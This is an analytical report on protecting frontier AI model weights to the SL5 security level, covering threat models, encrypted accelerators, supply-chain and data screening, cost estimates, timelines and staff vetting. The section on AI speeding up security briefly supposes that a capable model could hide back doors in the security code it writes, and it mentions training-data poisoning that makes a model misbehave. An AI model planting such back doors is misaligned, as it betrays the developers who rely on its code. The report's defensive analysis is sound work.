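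Signed code isn't enough if an attacker controls the machine it runs on. An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does the calculations, is attached to a host computer with an ordinary processor and operating system. That host can often access the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that block this access themselves, so that an attacker who takes over the host still can't see the weights. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before the host can access them. Links between accelerators have to be encrypted too, in case someone taps a cable.

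The chips also need to resist physical tampering, prove that they are genuine, and reject unsigned instructions. Even then, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out. One proposed defence is to let the chip run only approved sequences of operations. Another is to merge many operations into larger blocks that the developer has checked as a whole, which makes the software more complicated. Engineers would also lose some freedom to inspect memory when debugging, because the design is meant to hide it.

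### Checking what comes in

Someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses every other defence. A developer would therefore have to keep a record of its suppliers, assess them continuously, and pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors. It would also have to inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays and electrical tests, and test a sample of each batch of accelerators to check that the security features work.

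With these checks, developers can no longer buy the newest parts from whoever can deliver them first. The checks also push developers towards at least two suppliers for each critical part, which may be impossible where only one company makes a competitive product. In that case, the draft calls for other safeguards. RAND's SL5 list is stricter about software, which the developer must write itself or get from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community.

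Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply, because an attacker could plant text or images in it that later cause a model to misbehave. Developers take in vast amounts of outside data, so screening all of it would be a large task even if the screening worked well. The draft describes the best defences now available as insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

### What nobody can buy yet

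In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was out of reach, partly because it wanted developers to serve customers from sealed devices and knew of no working version for AI. The idea comes from hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a secret key without revealing it. A frontier model is much larger than a key and is spread across many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND couldn't say how the devices should share weights with each other, or how to prevent an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the outputs.

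Suitable accelerators were also unavailable as of March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the host's processor to protect their memory and check code, a dependence the draft is meant to remove. Commercial chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that the host's processor can be left out of the trusted part of the system, but it is far from being a product that developers can buy in bulk. Chipmakers have to include these features before they finalise a design, so developers can't add them to chips they already own.

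Some of the missing technology may already exist inside governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to share its methods for making hardware tamper-resistant, which it has sometimes withheld because they are sensitive. He also wants it to fund better tools for checking software, since large AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. He thinks no existing facility or security plan can both allow full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state's priority operations.

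Private companies may not be able to fill all of these gaps even with unlimited money. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they say that solving the data-screening problem needs research breakthroughs that may not come.

### Would it work?

RAND's experts disagreed about whether even all of this would seriously hinder an OC5 attacker, and about whether anyone needs to go beyond SL3.

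RAND doesn't set out each side's reasoning, but it reports that opinions varied especially widely on two kinds of attack: spying on a machine through its emissions or other side effects, and using a large supply of zero-days. Much of what SL4 and SL5 add, such as shielding and extra independent layers, is a response to those two. Someone who thinks such attacks are rare will see little benefit beyond SL3, while someone who thinks states carry them out routinely may conclude that a few more layers won't help.

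Past breaches give the pessimists some support. RAND lists access to air-gapped networks among its attacks, and names US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Its experts also gave an OC5 operation a better than 80 percent chance of planting a job candidate in an average technology company. An SL5 developer would screen people much more carefully but would also be a much more attractive target.

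Those cases are only partly comparable to weight theft, though. Getting a small malicious program into an isolated network, or a few secret documents out of one, is easier than getting terabytes out through a deliberately slow connection. A defender of weights can tolerate an attacker seeing some outputs, or even running some code, as long as the bulk of the file stays inside. SL5 is therefore more plausible for weights than for algorithmic insights, which an employee can remember and take home. But the limit on outgoing data has to cover every way out, including drives that people carry through the door.

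The view that SL3 is enough seems harder to defend. SL3 caps the output of only some interfaces and still depends on trusted software at critical points, and a state with many zero-days is well equipped to break software. SL3 could still be enough if states rarely use their best attacks for fear of exposing them, but relying on that would be a large risk for a developer.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers need solid basic security infrastructure and that confidential computing is an important next step for protecting weights. They agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones contributed most to security. This makes it hard to design a cheaper version of SL5, because nobody can say with much confidence which of the expensive measures a developer could leave out.

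## How much money would it take?

Bringing a one-gigawatt AI campus up to SL5 might add $3 billion to $11 billion to construction costs and $0.4 billion to $1.9 billion a year to operating costs. An ordinary campus of that size costs about $44 billion to build, so security would add about 7 to 25 percent. These are rough estimates, based on the unit prices listed below and on assumptions where there are no prices. Nobody seems to have published a proper breakdown.

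### The published estimates

The main public figure comes from Nevo, who wrote in 2025 that building full-scale SL5 facilities owned by the US government would require "tens of billions in funding". He doesn't specify the number or size of the facilities, and he doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of chips and buildings.

Nevo's "tens of billions" probably means the whole cost of a data centre, including security. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. Tens of billions would buy one or two ordinary campuses. If Nevo's figure covered security alone, protecting a campus could cost as much as building it, and nothing in his list of measures suggests that.

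Nevo wants the government to first build small pilot facilities that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. At Epoch AI's average price, a 10-megawatt pilot would cost about $440 million, not including any extra security.

Other sources are vaguer about money. In 2024 RAND said that if AI improved quickly, sufficient security would need investments "well beyond" what companies were on course to make. In 2026 it was more optimistic about feasibility, saying that developers could use proven technologies to build data centres for running finished models to SL5. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, and there probably won't be a reliable price until that work is done. Anthropic has said only that the costs of its ASL-3 safeguards were reasonable.

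It is also hard to price a building without a specification. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the most widely used security standards weren't designed for AI training, so developers have to improvise. The US standards agency NIST now has a draft on AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the draft contains a reference design and an analysis of security gaps. Companies can still ask NIST to change the draft, so a builder couldn't yet quote a price for it.

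### What shielded buildings cost

The best data on unit prices is for SCIFs, the US government's shielded rooms for intelligence work. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says that small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. Labour adds to the price because everyone who works on the building must be a US citizen and some need security clearances.

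These prices are for whole rooms, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from security. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) separates out that cost by adding a percentage for each security feature to the price of ordinary office space. The guidance expired in 2014, but the proportions are still informative.

The worked example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States, without radio shielding. Ordinary office space there would cost $252 per square foot. Secure construction, including extra walls and soundproofing, adds $202 per square foot. Security administration, which includes watching the builders to make sure nobody tampers with the building, adds another $227.

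An SL5 campus would be much larger, would need radio shielding, and would face the highest level of threat. Under the Corps's factors for those conditions, secure construction adds 140 percent to the office price, half of it for radio shielding, and security administration adds another 130 percent. On the same $252 base, the total premium is about $680 per square foot in 2012 dollars, or perhaps $1,360 today if building costs have doubled since then.

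OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, gives a realistic floor area. DatacenterDynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* describes eight buildings with about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts of total power. Epoch AI finds that total power is typically about 1.3 times what the servers use, so the servers at Abilene would use close to one gigawatt.

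At Plante Moran's $500 per square foot, shielding all 4 million square feet would cost $2 billion. The Corps's formula, adjusted for inflation, gives about $5.4 billion, which is probably a little high because large buildings cost less per square foot than the small SCIF in the example. A range of $2 billion to $5 billion seems reasonable. The low end treats the full price of a SCIF as an added cost, and the whole range leaves out the second layer of shielding that the SL5 Task Force wants around the racks, which has no public price.

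In his notes on the Abilene site, Lockwood gives an estimated cost of $292 million for one 482,000-square-foot building, plus $140 million to fit it out. Eight of those would cost about $3.5 billion, and SL5 construction could more than double that. But the buildings are less than a tenth of the cost of the campus. Most of the other $40 billion goes on chips, networking, power and cooling.

### What encryption costs in computing power

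Confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs, uses some of the equipment's capacity. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this loss by running the same workloads with the protections on and then off, on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures for this loss, but they also report some high ones.

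The protections hardly slow the calculations, because almost all of the slowdown comes from moving data and instructions. Every command the host computer sends to a chip takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one synthetic test, each step of producing text involved about 181 commands. With the protections on, sending them one at a time made the step 2.4 times slower, but the slowdown was only 4 percent when the software bundled them into a single command.

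Two developers with identical chips could pay very different amounts to secure their weights, depending on their software and the length of their models' answers. On a single chip with unmodified software, Asad and Grunseid measured a 34 to 39 percent loss of throughput, the amount of work done per second. After software fixes, the loss was typically around 1 percent. When a large model ran across four or eight chips, the loss was 1.5 to 3 percent with well-configured software and long answers, but about 14 percent with short answers.

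Training costs more to secure because the chips constantly exchange results, and encryption slows the links between them by 10 to 18 percent. In one test, a training step went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, so the machine did about 12 percent less work per second. Using lower-precision numbers, which normally speeds training up, made the slowdown worse because the calculations became faster while the encrypted exchanges didn't.

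Results on Nvidia's older H100 chip also depend on how much data has to move. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested a machine that kept swapping models in and out of the chip's memory. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher with the protections off. A developer that keeps one model loaded would avoid most of that slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap in throughput, although a larger model reached its maximum load sooner with the protections on.

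| Workload | Chips | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, well configured | 4 to 8 B200s | 1.5–3% |
| Running a model, unmodified software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Training, standard precision | 8 B200s | 10–12% |
| Training, lower precision | 8 B200s | 19% |
| Running several models, with constant swapping | 1 H100 | 31–41% |

None of these tests covers training across thousands of machines, the case that matters most to a frontier developer. Asad and Grunseid explain that today's protections block the usual direct route between a chip's memory and the network, so data has to pass through the host computer at each end. They found that the encrypted route between host and chip was 15 to 19 times slower than the normal one. The 10 to 12 percent loss is therefore probably a minimum for large training runs on current chips. A new industry standard could restore the direct route, but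 the hardware they tested doesn't support it yet.

The measurements are also for weaker protection than SL5 requires, and nobody knows how fast the chips that the Task Force wants would be.

If encryption reduces throughput by 5 percent on $40 billion of equipment, the developer in effect loses $2 billion of equipment, which equals the low estimate for shielding the entire campus. A 12 percent loss is worth $4.8 billion, close to the high estimate. A 35 percent loss from badly configured software is worth $14 billion, far more than the high estimate for shielding.

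The same loss can be stated per year. In a later cost model, Epoch AI puts the annual cost of owning and running one gigawatt of servers at $8.5 billion, with the price of the hardware spread over its useful life. Five percent of that is $425 million a year, or about $2.1 billion over five years, so the two methods roughly agree. (The annual figure would be about $13 billion if the hardware lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven.)

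### An example: one gigawatt

The remaining costs have no published prices, so the example needs some assumptions. In it, the developer builds a campus the size of Abilene, with one gigawatt of servers, to SL5 from the start.

Hardware changes include new security features in the chips, tests on each batch, encryption devices for network links, and extra suppliers. The example assumes that these add 2 to 10 percent to the $30 billion cost of the computing hardware. Chipmakers would pay the same for design work however many secure chips they sold, so the true figure depends heavily on how many customers want them.

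For software, a plausible middle case is 1,000 engineers working for three years at $500,000 a year each, or $1.5 billion. The range in the table is $500 million to $3 billion. The cost depends heavily on automation. Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build on an existing programme and develop tools that rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. If those tools work well, the cost could fall towards the low end. A developer could also use the new software at its other sites without paying for it again.

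Staffing a guard post day and night takes about five people. Sixty posts at $150,000 per guard would cost $45 million a year, and 200 security specialists at $400,000 each would add $80 million. The high case has three times as many posts and specialists. These figures leave out vetting and any work that intelligence agencies do for the developer.

Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises, in which US military and intelligence agencies attack the site using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials. At RAND's figure of $10 million for an OC4 operation, four exercises a year would cost $40 million. Rehearsing a full OC5 operation every quarter could cost up to $4 billion a year, so even the government would have to test parts of the system separately. The high case includes $200 million for these exercises.

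The last item is downtime. Some repairs at SL5 will have to wait for approved people and parts. FAI also points out that lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain a breach. The assumed loss for the example campus is 1 to 3 percent of the year, or 4 to 11 days.

| Cost | Paid | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings | Once | $2.0bn | $5.0bn | SCIF prices × 4 million sq ft |
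| Hardware changes | Once | $0.6bn | $3.0bn | Assumed 2–10% of $30bn |
| Rewritten software | Once | $0.5bn | $3.0bn | Assumed 1,000–6,000 engineer-years |
| Total, one-off | | $3.1bn | $11.0bn | |
| Throughput lost to encryption | Yearly | $0.17bn | $1.02bn | 2–12% of $8.5bn |
| Guards and security staff | Yearly | $0.13bn | $0.38bn | Assumed numbers and pay |
| Red-teaming | Yearly | $0.04bn | $0.20bn | Assumed four exercises |
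| Downtime | Yearly | $0.09bn | $0.26bn | Assumed 1–3% of $8.5bn |
| Total, yearly | | $0.4bn | $1.9bn | |

In the high case, more than half of the yearly cost comes from lost throughput, which is also the estimate most likely to be wrong. If training across many machines lost 30 percent of throughput rather than 12 percent, the high case would rise to about $3.4 billion a year. In the low case, the campus only runs finished models, which is closer to RAND's design than to the Task Force's.

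The table doesn't include the cost of opening late. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They estimate that a US site would lose about $178 million of its lifetime value from a three-month delay and about $550 million from a one-year delay, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Multiplying by ten gives $1.8 billion and $5.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. They warn that the trends in their model are more reliable than the specific figures, but a year spent waiting for shielding or secure chips could clearly cost as much as the shielding itself.

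### Building it in or adding it later

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises developers against saving money now by building an ordinary campus and upgrading it only if the threat gets worse. It draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concludes that adding security from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only option.

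Shielding, for example, is harder to add to a finished building than to a new one. Every cable, pipe and door that passes through the radio barrier needs special treatment. An architect can plan for a few openings, but in a finished building someone has to find all of them and work around running machines. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* describes this problem in existing SCIFs. New rules call for materials such as radio-blocking foil, so many of these rooms need an expensive and comprehensive upgrade even though they were built to be secure.

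Closing a working data centre also costs more than opening one late. An owner who opens late can often put off buying the chips and still earn most of the revenue later, whereas chips already installed lose value while they sit idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus that closed for six months would lose nearly $12 billion in sales, more than the one-off cost of SL5 in the high case. The owner could reduce this loss by closing one building at a time, or by waiting until it replaces the chips, which happens every four years in the Carnegie model.

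Building early is risky because the requirements may change. Area Development reports that the US government was updating its SCIF rules in 2025 for the first time since 2010, and that contractors would generally have four to five years to comply. The SL5 Task Force's draft is only at version 0.1, so a developer that follows it closely today could spend billions on shielding and still have to rebuild parts of the campus when the final version comes out.

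### Compared with what companies and attackers spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report after their first-quarter results. The one-off cost of securing one campus is 0.4 to 1.5 percent of that. Adding the same 7 to 25 percent to everything they build would cost roughly $50 billion to $180 billion, but most of their data centres don't hold frontier weights and wouldn't need it. Cost alone is probably not what makes SL5 impractical for companies of this size. Smaller developers, and those that rent computing power, could find SL5 much harder to afford.

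The cost looks worse for the defender when compared with the attacker's budget. RAND assumes an OC5 operation has a budget of up to $1 billion. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about that much. Protecting the one-gigawatt campus for five years would cost $5 billion to $20 billion, or 5 to 20 times that maximum.

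That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the attacker pays for one operation while the same defences work against every attacker for as long as the developer maintains them. Five failed operations would cost attackers up to $5 billion and gain them nothing, although states can reuse some of their tools. The developer's larger problem is having to pay to protect every site that holds a copy of the weights, while an attacker only needs to get into the weakest one.

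## How many years would it take?

Published estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from one to five years, mostly because they start from different points and count different work. For a whole frontier development effort starting from today's security, three to five years seems more realistic than one. That would be too late for the models that developers hope to build by 2028.

### The published timetables

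The longest estimate comes from RAND, which wrote in 2024 that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave five years as an example rather than a forecast. It also doubted that the work would happen unless someone pushed for it, so the five years should be counted from whenever the work starts.

Jeffrey Ladish gave the same number in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, but he took it from RAND's short interim report, so it isn't a second estimate. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on Anthropic's security team. He said some of the research and development might take as long as five years, and added that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was true. In his summary, he gave five years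 as the time needed to reach SL5. In RAND's final wording, the five years include both inventing the security measures and putting them in place, so SL5 would be further off if the research alone took that long.

In 2025, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposed a national sprint that would take two to three years. He doesn't explain why this is shorter. Government coordination might account for some of the difference, but the sprint also has the more modest goal of having the tools ready in case the country needs them. He would require new security hardware to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, roughly the point when engineers have tested a component in realistic conditions, which is too early for a developer to order thousands of chips.

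The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives what appears to be an older target of three to six months for switching it on. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said developers weren't on track to have the option at all.

Dean has the shortest estimate, 12 months from SL3 to SL5. In his scenario, China steals the best American model in early 2027, and the US government responds by making AI security a top priority. He also assumes that AI is doing much of the work by then, making AI research 5 times faster by April 2027 and 25 times faster by August.

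| Estimate | What it covers | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Developing and deploying the critical measures | Perhaps 5 years | 2029, if work began in 2024 |
| Nevo, 2025 | Having the option of SL5 | 2–3 years | 2027–2028, if work began in 2025 |
| SL5 Task Force, 2026 | Having the option of SL5, then switching it on | Up to 6 months after the decision | 2028 to mid-2030 |
| Dean, 2025 | Going from SL3 to SL5 in an emergency | 12 months | December 2027, in the scenario |

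These sources are not very independent of each other. Nevo led the work behind the first estimate and made the second, and the Task Force takes its definition of SL5 from RAND.

### What security professionals expected

Dean bases his estimate partly on polls at two AI security workshops. Thirty people attended the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, and 27 of them answered. The second, held online in January 2025, had ten participants and a 90 percent response rate, so probably nine answered.

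| Statement | Workshop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | November 2024 | 78% agreed, 15% neutral, 7% disagreed |
| No AI company will reach SL5 voluntarily, without legal pressure and government help | November 2024 | 63% agreed, 19% neutral, 19% disagreed |
| If AI security were the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, an entire frontier development effort could reach SL5 in under six months | November 2024 | 22% agreed, 22% neutral, 56% disagreed |
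| OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, will meet SL5 before 2028 | January 2025 | 41.5% chance |
| If a state steals frontier weights in 2027, the US government will find out in under a month | January 2025 | 46.9% chance |
| If the government learns that China has stolen a model with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, it will urgently raise security to SL5 within six months | January 2025 | 32.8% chance |

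Dean infers his 12-month estimate directly from the last answer, but the poll doesn't really support it. Participants had to judge both whether the government would act urgently and whether it would succeed, so a low number could reflect doubts about politics as much as about engineering. The $100 billion question is a better test of what is technically possible. Most participants thought six months was too short even with that budget, but their answers are as consistent with five years as with one.

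The Stargate question is more useful. In January 2025 the participants thought it slightly more likely than not that a large cluster would still fall short of SL5 three years later. That fits RAND's and the Task Force's dates better than it fits a quick upgrade. Dean raised the probability of reaching SL5 because his scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement than the participants may have had in mind. With less than 15 months left until 2028, and the Task Force's standard still a first draft in March 2026, that probability is now probably well below 41.5 percent.

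### What sets the pace

Much of the work can happen at the same time, so the total time depends on the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another, called the critical path. The durations in the next table are assumptions chosen to show how the tasks combine.

| Task | Years | Can money speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: agree on features, design, manufacture, install | 4 | Only a little |
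| Buildings: design, build, shield, inspect | 3 | Partly |
| Software: replace, check and sign | 3 | Partly |
| Staff: set up a vetting programme, recruit, clear the queue | 2 | Partly, but new laws may be necessary |
| Final testing, moving in and learning new routines | 0.5 | Only a little |

These tasks would take 12.5 years if done one after another. If the first four run in parallel and the last one follows, the total is 4.5 years, because the chips take the longest. A developer that relied on physical security instead of new chips could finish in 3.5 years, though it would be harder to call the result SL5. If everything except the last task is ready in advance, the remaining work takes six months, which the Task Force calls activation.

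On these assumptions, the published estimates mostly agree. Starting from scratch would take about five years, and six months is possible only after years of preparation. Dean's estimate of 12 months doesn't fit unless chips and shielded buildings already exist or the government accepts weaker security.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that new chip security features take years to develop, and that an AI developer can't influence a chipmaker's plans after the fact. Money can pay for more engineers and a guaranteed place in the factory's queue, but each chip must still go through the same manufacturing steps in order. If testers find a flaw in the finished hardware, making a new version could easily add most of a year.

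Extra money can speed up construction more than inspection, because a builder can work on several halls at once, but inspectors need a finished room to inspect. If the company's own security chief approves the building, as the Task Force proposes, the company at least doesn't have to wait for a government office to do it.

Nevo's plan has a longer sequence of steps than the one in the table. He wants a feasibility study first, then small pilot facilities, and full-scale construction only after the pilots succeed. If the study and pilots took two years, the buildings would be ready after five years and would delay the rest of the work, bringing the total to 5.5 years. A government could save time by starting the main buildings before the pilots finish, but it might have to rebuild parts of them.

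Vetting staff doesn't delay the project if it is finished before the building opens. But some of it has to happen at the beginning, because a spy who helps design the system could do more damage than one who joins later. Nevo thinks that screening AI staff properly may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Congress could pass such a law within weeks, but it could also take much longer or never pass one.

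Researchers need time to learn new routines because they can't fully practise them until the network exists, though they could start early by using restricted interfaces on ordinary hardware. RAND thought in 2024 that developers could complete most of its urgent first steps, including keeping the weights in fewer places and letting fewer people access them, within about a year if they made them a priority. If about 1,000 employees still had access a year later, as Dean assumed, developers were slow to make even the changes that didn't depend on chips or buildings.

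RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, but a developer that has to move up several levels in a few years should start the slow items of the higher levels immediately. RAND left measures that need novel research off its SL5 list, so its timetable doesn't have to allow for scientific breakthroughs. The Task Force's timetable does, to some extent, because screening training data is still an unsolved problem.

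### Would AI speed this up?

AI can already write and check a lot of code, so it could shorten the software work considerably. If it cut that work from three years to one, the developer would save money, but the schedule above wouldn't change, because the chips would still take four years. AI may also help engineers design and verify chips, but it can't do much about the time it takes to make them, put up a building or get a law through Congress.

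Attackers can already use AI to find security flaws while this work is under way. Thiergart mentions that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Much stronger models have come out since. Nevo expects attackers to benefit first because they can try a new tool on existing systems right away, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate the rollout.

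Fixing flaws is often slower than finding them. RAND reported in 2024 that about 40 percent of websites had security problems that automated scans could already detect. It also described ProxyNotShell, a flaw that Microsoft took months to fix properly while attackers exploited it on a large scale. A tool that finds bugs ten times faster doesn't help much if owners still take as long to fix them.

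AI could also help the defender. A developer can use a model to search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and can keep searching until the model finds nothing more. An earlier RAND study found that a flaw kept secret typically goes five years before an outsider discovers it too. If AI shortened that to a few months, states would lose much of the value of the flaws they have stockpiled. Searching would work best in a weight enclave, which runs very little code.

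The developer also has to trust the AI that writes its security software. Dean points out that a sufficiently capable model could hide back doors in the code people ask it to write. Thiergart and colleagues worry that outsiders could plant code designed to fool AI reviewers. And if one model writes all eight of RAND's independent layers, it may make the same mistake in each. Checking for these problems would take some of the time AI saves.

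AI will probably make a finished SL5 system stronger without making it arrive much sooner. Until then, most of a developer's systems will be ordinary ones, where attackers gain the most from AI.

### Compared with the developers' own dates

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sets March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues quoted Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor. Their standard is meant mainly to protect a model that could do this.

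If activation takes six months, everything else must be ready by September 2027, 11 months from now, for SL5 to be running in March 2028. On the assumptions above, a developer starting from scratch would have had to begin in September 2023 to meet that date. One that began today would finish in spring 2031, or in spring 2030 without new chips. The Task Force's dates are a little earlier, but even if the option existed at the start of 2028, SL5 wouldn't be running until that summer. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 on the current path.

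Work published in mid-2026 doesn't suggest the gap is about to close. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advised developers that might need the top levels of protection for their insights to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, and said full implementation might be years away. RAND's August plan for an SL5 data centre that runs finished models details how to get from a concept to circuits, but it is still a design.

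AI progress could also be slower than the developers hope. If OpenAI reached its target two years late, a developer that started now and did without new chips could be ready at about the same time as OpenAI got there. A two-year delay wouldn't be surprising, since company targets like this are uncertain.

A smaller facility might be ready sooner. Nevo suggests using the pilots as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to be critical to protect. This would be much better than nothing, but the developer would have trained the model somewhere less secure, and moving it to a shelter wouldn't help if someone had already stolen a copy. To avoid that risk, the developer must have SL5 security in place before training begins, when it can only guess how capable the model will be.

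## How many people would it take, and who would be shut out?

Securing one large campus to SL5 might take about 750 extra staff, not far short of the 1,000 employees Dean assumed could work with the weights at a leading developer in 2025. Hiring them would be expensive but possible. Strict vetting is a harder problem because it could shut out many of the researchers whose work makes the models valuable, a large share of whom come from abroad.

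Frontier developers don't seem to publish the size of their security teams, and nobody yet runs an SL5 facility for frontier AI. The estimate of 750 is therefore based on the SL5 Task Force's draft rules and on assumptions about how a developer would carry them out.

### Five levels of trust

Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to give every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to protected models and critical systems. They describe the scheme as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances.

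| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Notify the company of travel, accept two-person approval |
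| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special handling rules, restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. Everyone completes it, including staff at SenL-1, but a company can check the answers only against sources legally open to private employers.

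The completed forms would also be worth stealing. Brundage points out that Chinese hackers took millions of clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. A file listing researchers' debts and foreign relatives would help an intelligence service decide whom to approach, so the developer would have to guard it almost as carefully as the weights.

The draft also calls for rescreening people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. For 1,000 people, that means between 670 and 920 rescreenings a year. If each takes one investigator a week, they would occupy 15 to 20 investigators full time.

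### Staffing a two-person rule

The draft requires at least two SenL-5 holders in a protected area at all times. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Anyone below SenL-5, including a SenL-4 employee or a visiting repair technician, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and someone must log what they do.

Covering one position around the clock takes about five people, so a pair takes ten. A campus with eight buildings and one pair in each would need 80 people at the highest level of trust just to keep the buildings open. Ten escorts on duty day and night would add 50.

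People also have to review incoming data that the automated screening flags. The draft lets a developer review all of it or only a sample large enough to check that the screening works. If the system flags 10,000 items per working day and each takes five minutes, a full review needs about 105 people, while a 10 percent sample needs about ten.

| Role | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 60 posts, around the clock | 300 |
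| Security specialists | As in the cost example | 200 |
| SenL-5 pairs | One pair in each of 8 buildings | 80 |
| Escorts | 10 on duty at all times | 50 |
| Data reviewers | 10,000 flagged items a day, all reviewed | 105 |
| Vetting investigators | 1,000 people to rescreen | 20 |
| Total | | About 750 |

The high case of the cost example has three times as many guards and specialists, which would bring the total to about 1,750 people. Some jobs could overlap, since a SenL-5 pair with little to do could escort a technician. But the table leaves out escorts for researchers and the engineers who would rewrite the developer's software.

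Researchers could need many escorts, because the protected areas include any office with a connection to the protected network. If 500 researchers worked in these areas and one escort could watch five of them, the developer would need 100 SenL-5 escorts on every shift. It could avoid this by giving all 500 researchers SenL-5, but then a level meant for custodians of the weights would cover most of the research staff. The Task Force probably doesn't want either outcome. A later draft could avoid both by letting SenL-4 holders work unescorted in offices outside the weight enclaves.

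Escorts also need the right skills. Brundage thinks that whenever someone gets near the chips, several people should be watching who know exactly what that person is doing. A guard can stop a technician from pocketing a drive but may not notice a harmful command. Watching an engineer properly takes another engineer, and AI developers already compete hard to hire engineers.

A developer also needs people to look for signs that a colleague has been recruited or threatened. The draft calls for a team of information security, personnel, legal and physical security staff with the power to suspend someone's access. In his essay for IFP, Nevo wants staff to have clear procedures for contacting the government if they receive threats or notice suspicious approaches. He adds that people who could single-handedly undermine a system's security may eventually need special protection.

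### Waiting for a clearance

A developer might prefer government clearances to its own version of them, but RAND's work on personnel vetting explains that applicants must need classified information for their official duties and have a government agency sponsor them. A developer's weights are a trade secret and not normally classified, so most of its researchers wouldn't qualify without a government contract or a change in the rules.

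Those who do qualify wait months for a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, counting only the fastest 90 percent of industry cases. For the second quarter of 2026, ClearanceJobs puts the waits at 243 and 197 days. Of the 243 days, the investigation takes 97 and the decision that follows takes 126.

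The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a much shorter figure of 57 days for Top Secret cases, but this covers only the investigation and again leaves out the slowest tenth. Jones explains in *DCSA Processing Times* that officials measure the wait in five different ways and sometimes revise the results. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that much of the data reported for 2020 to 2024 had underestimated the wait. Researchers with family and colleagues abroad could easily wait longer than average, because investigators have more to check.

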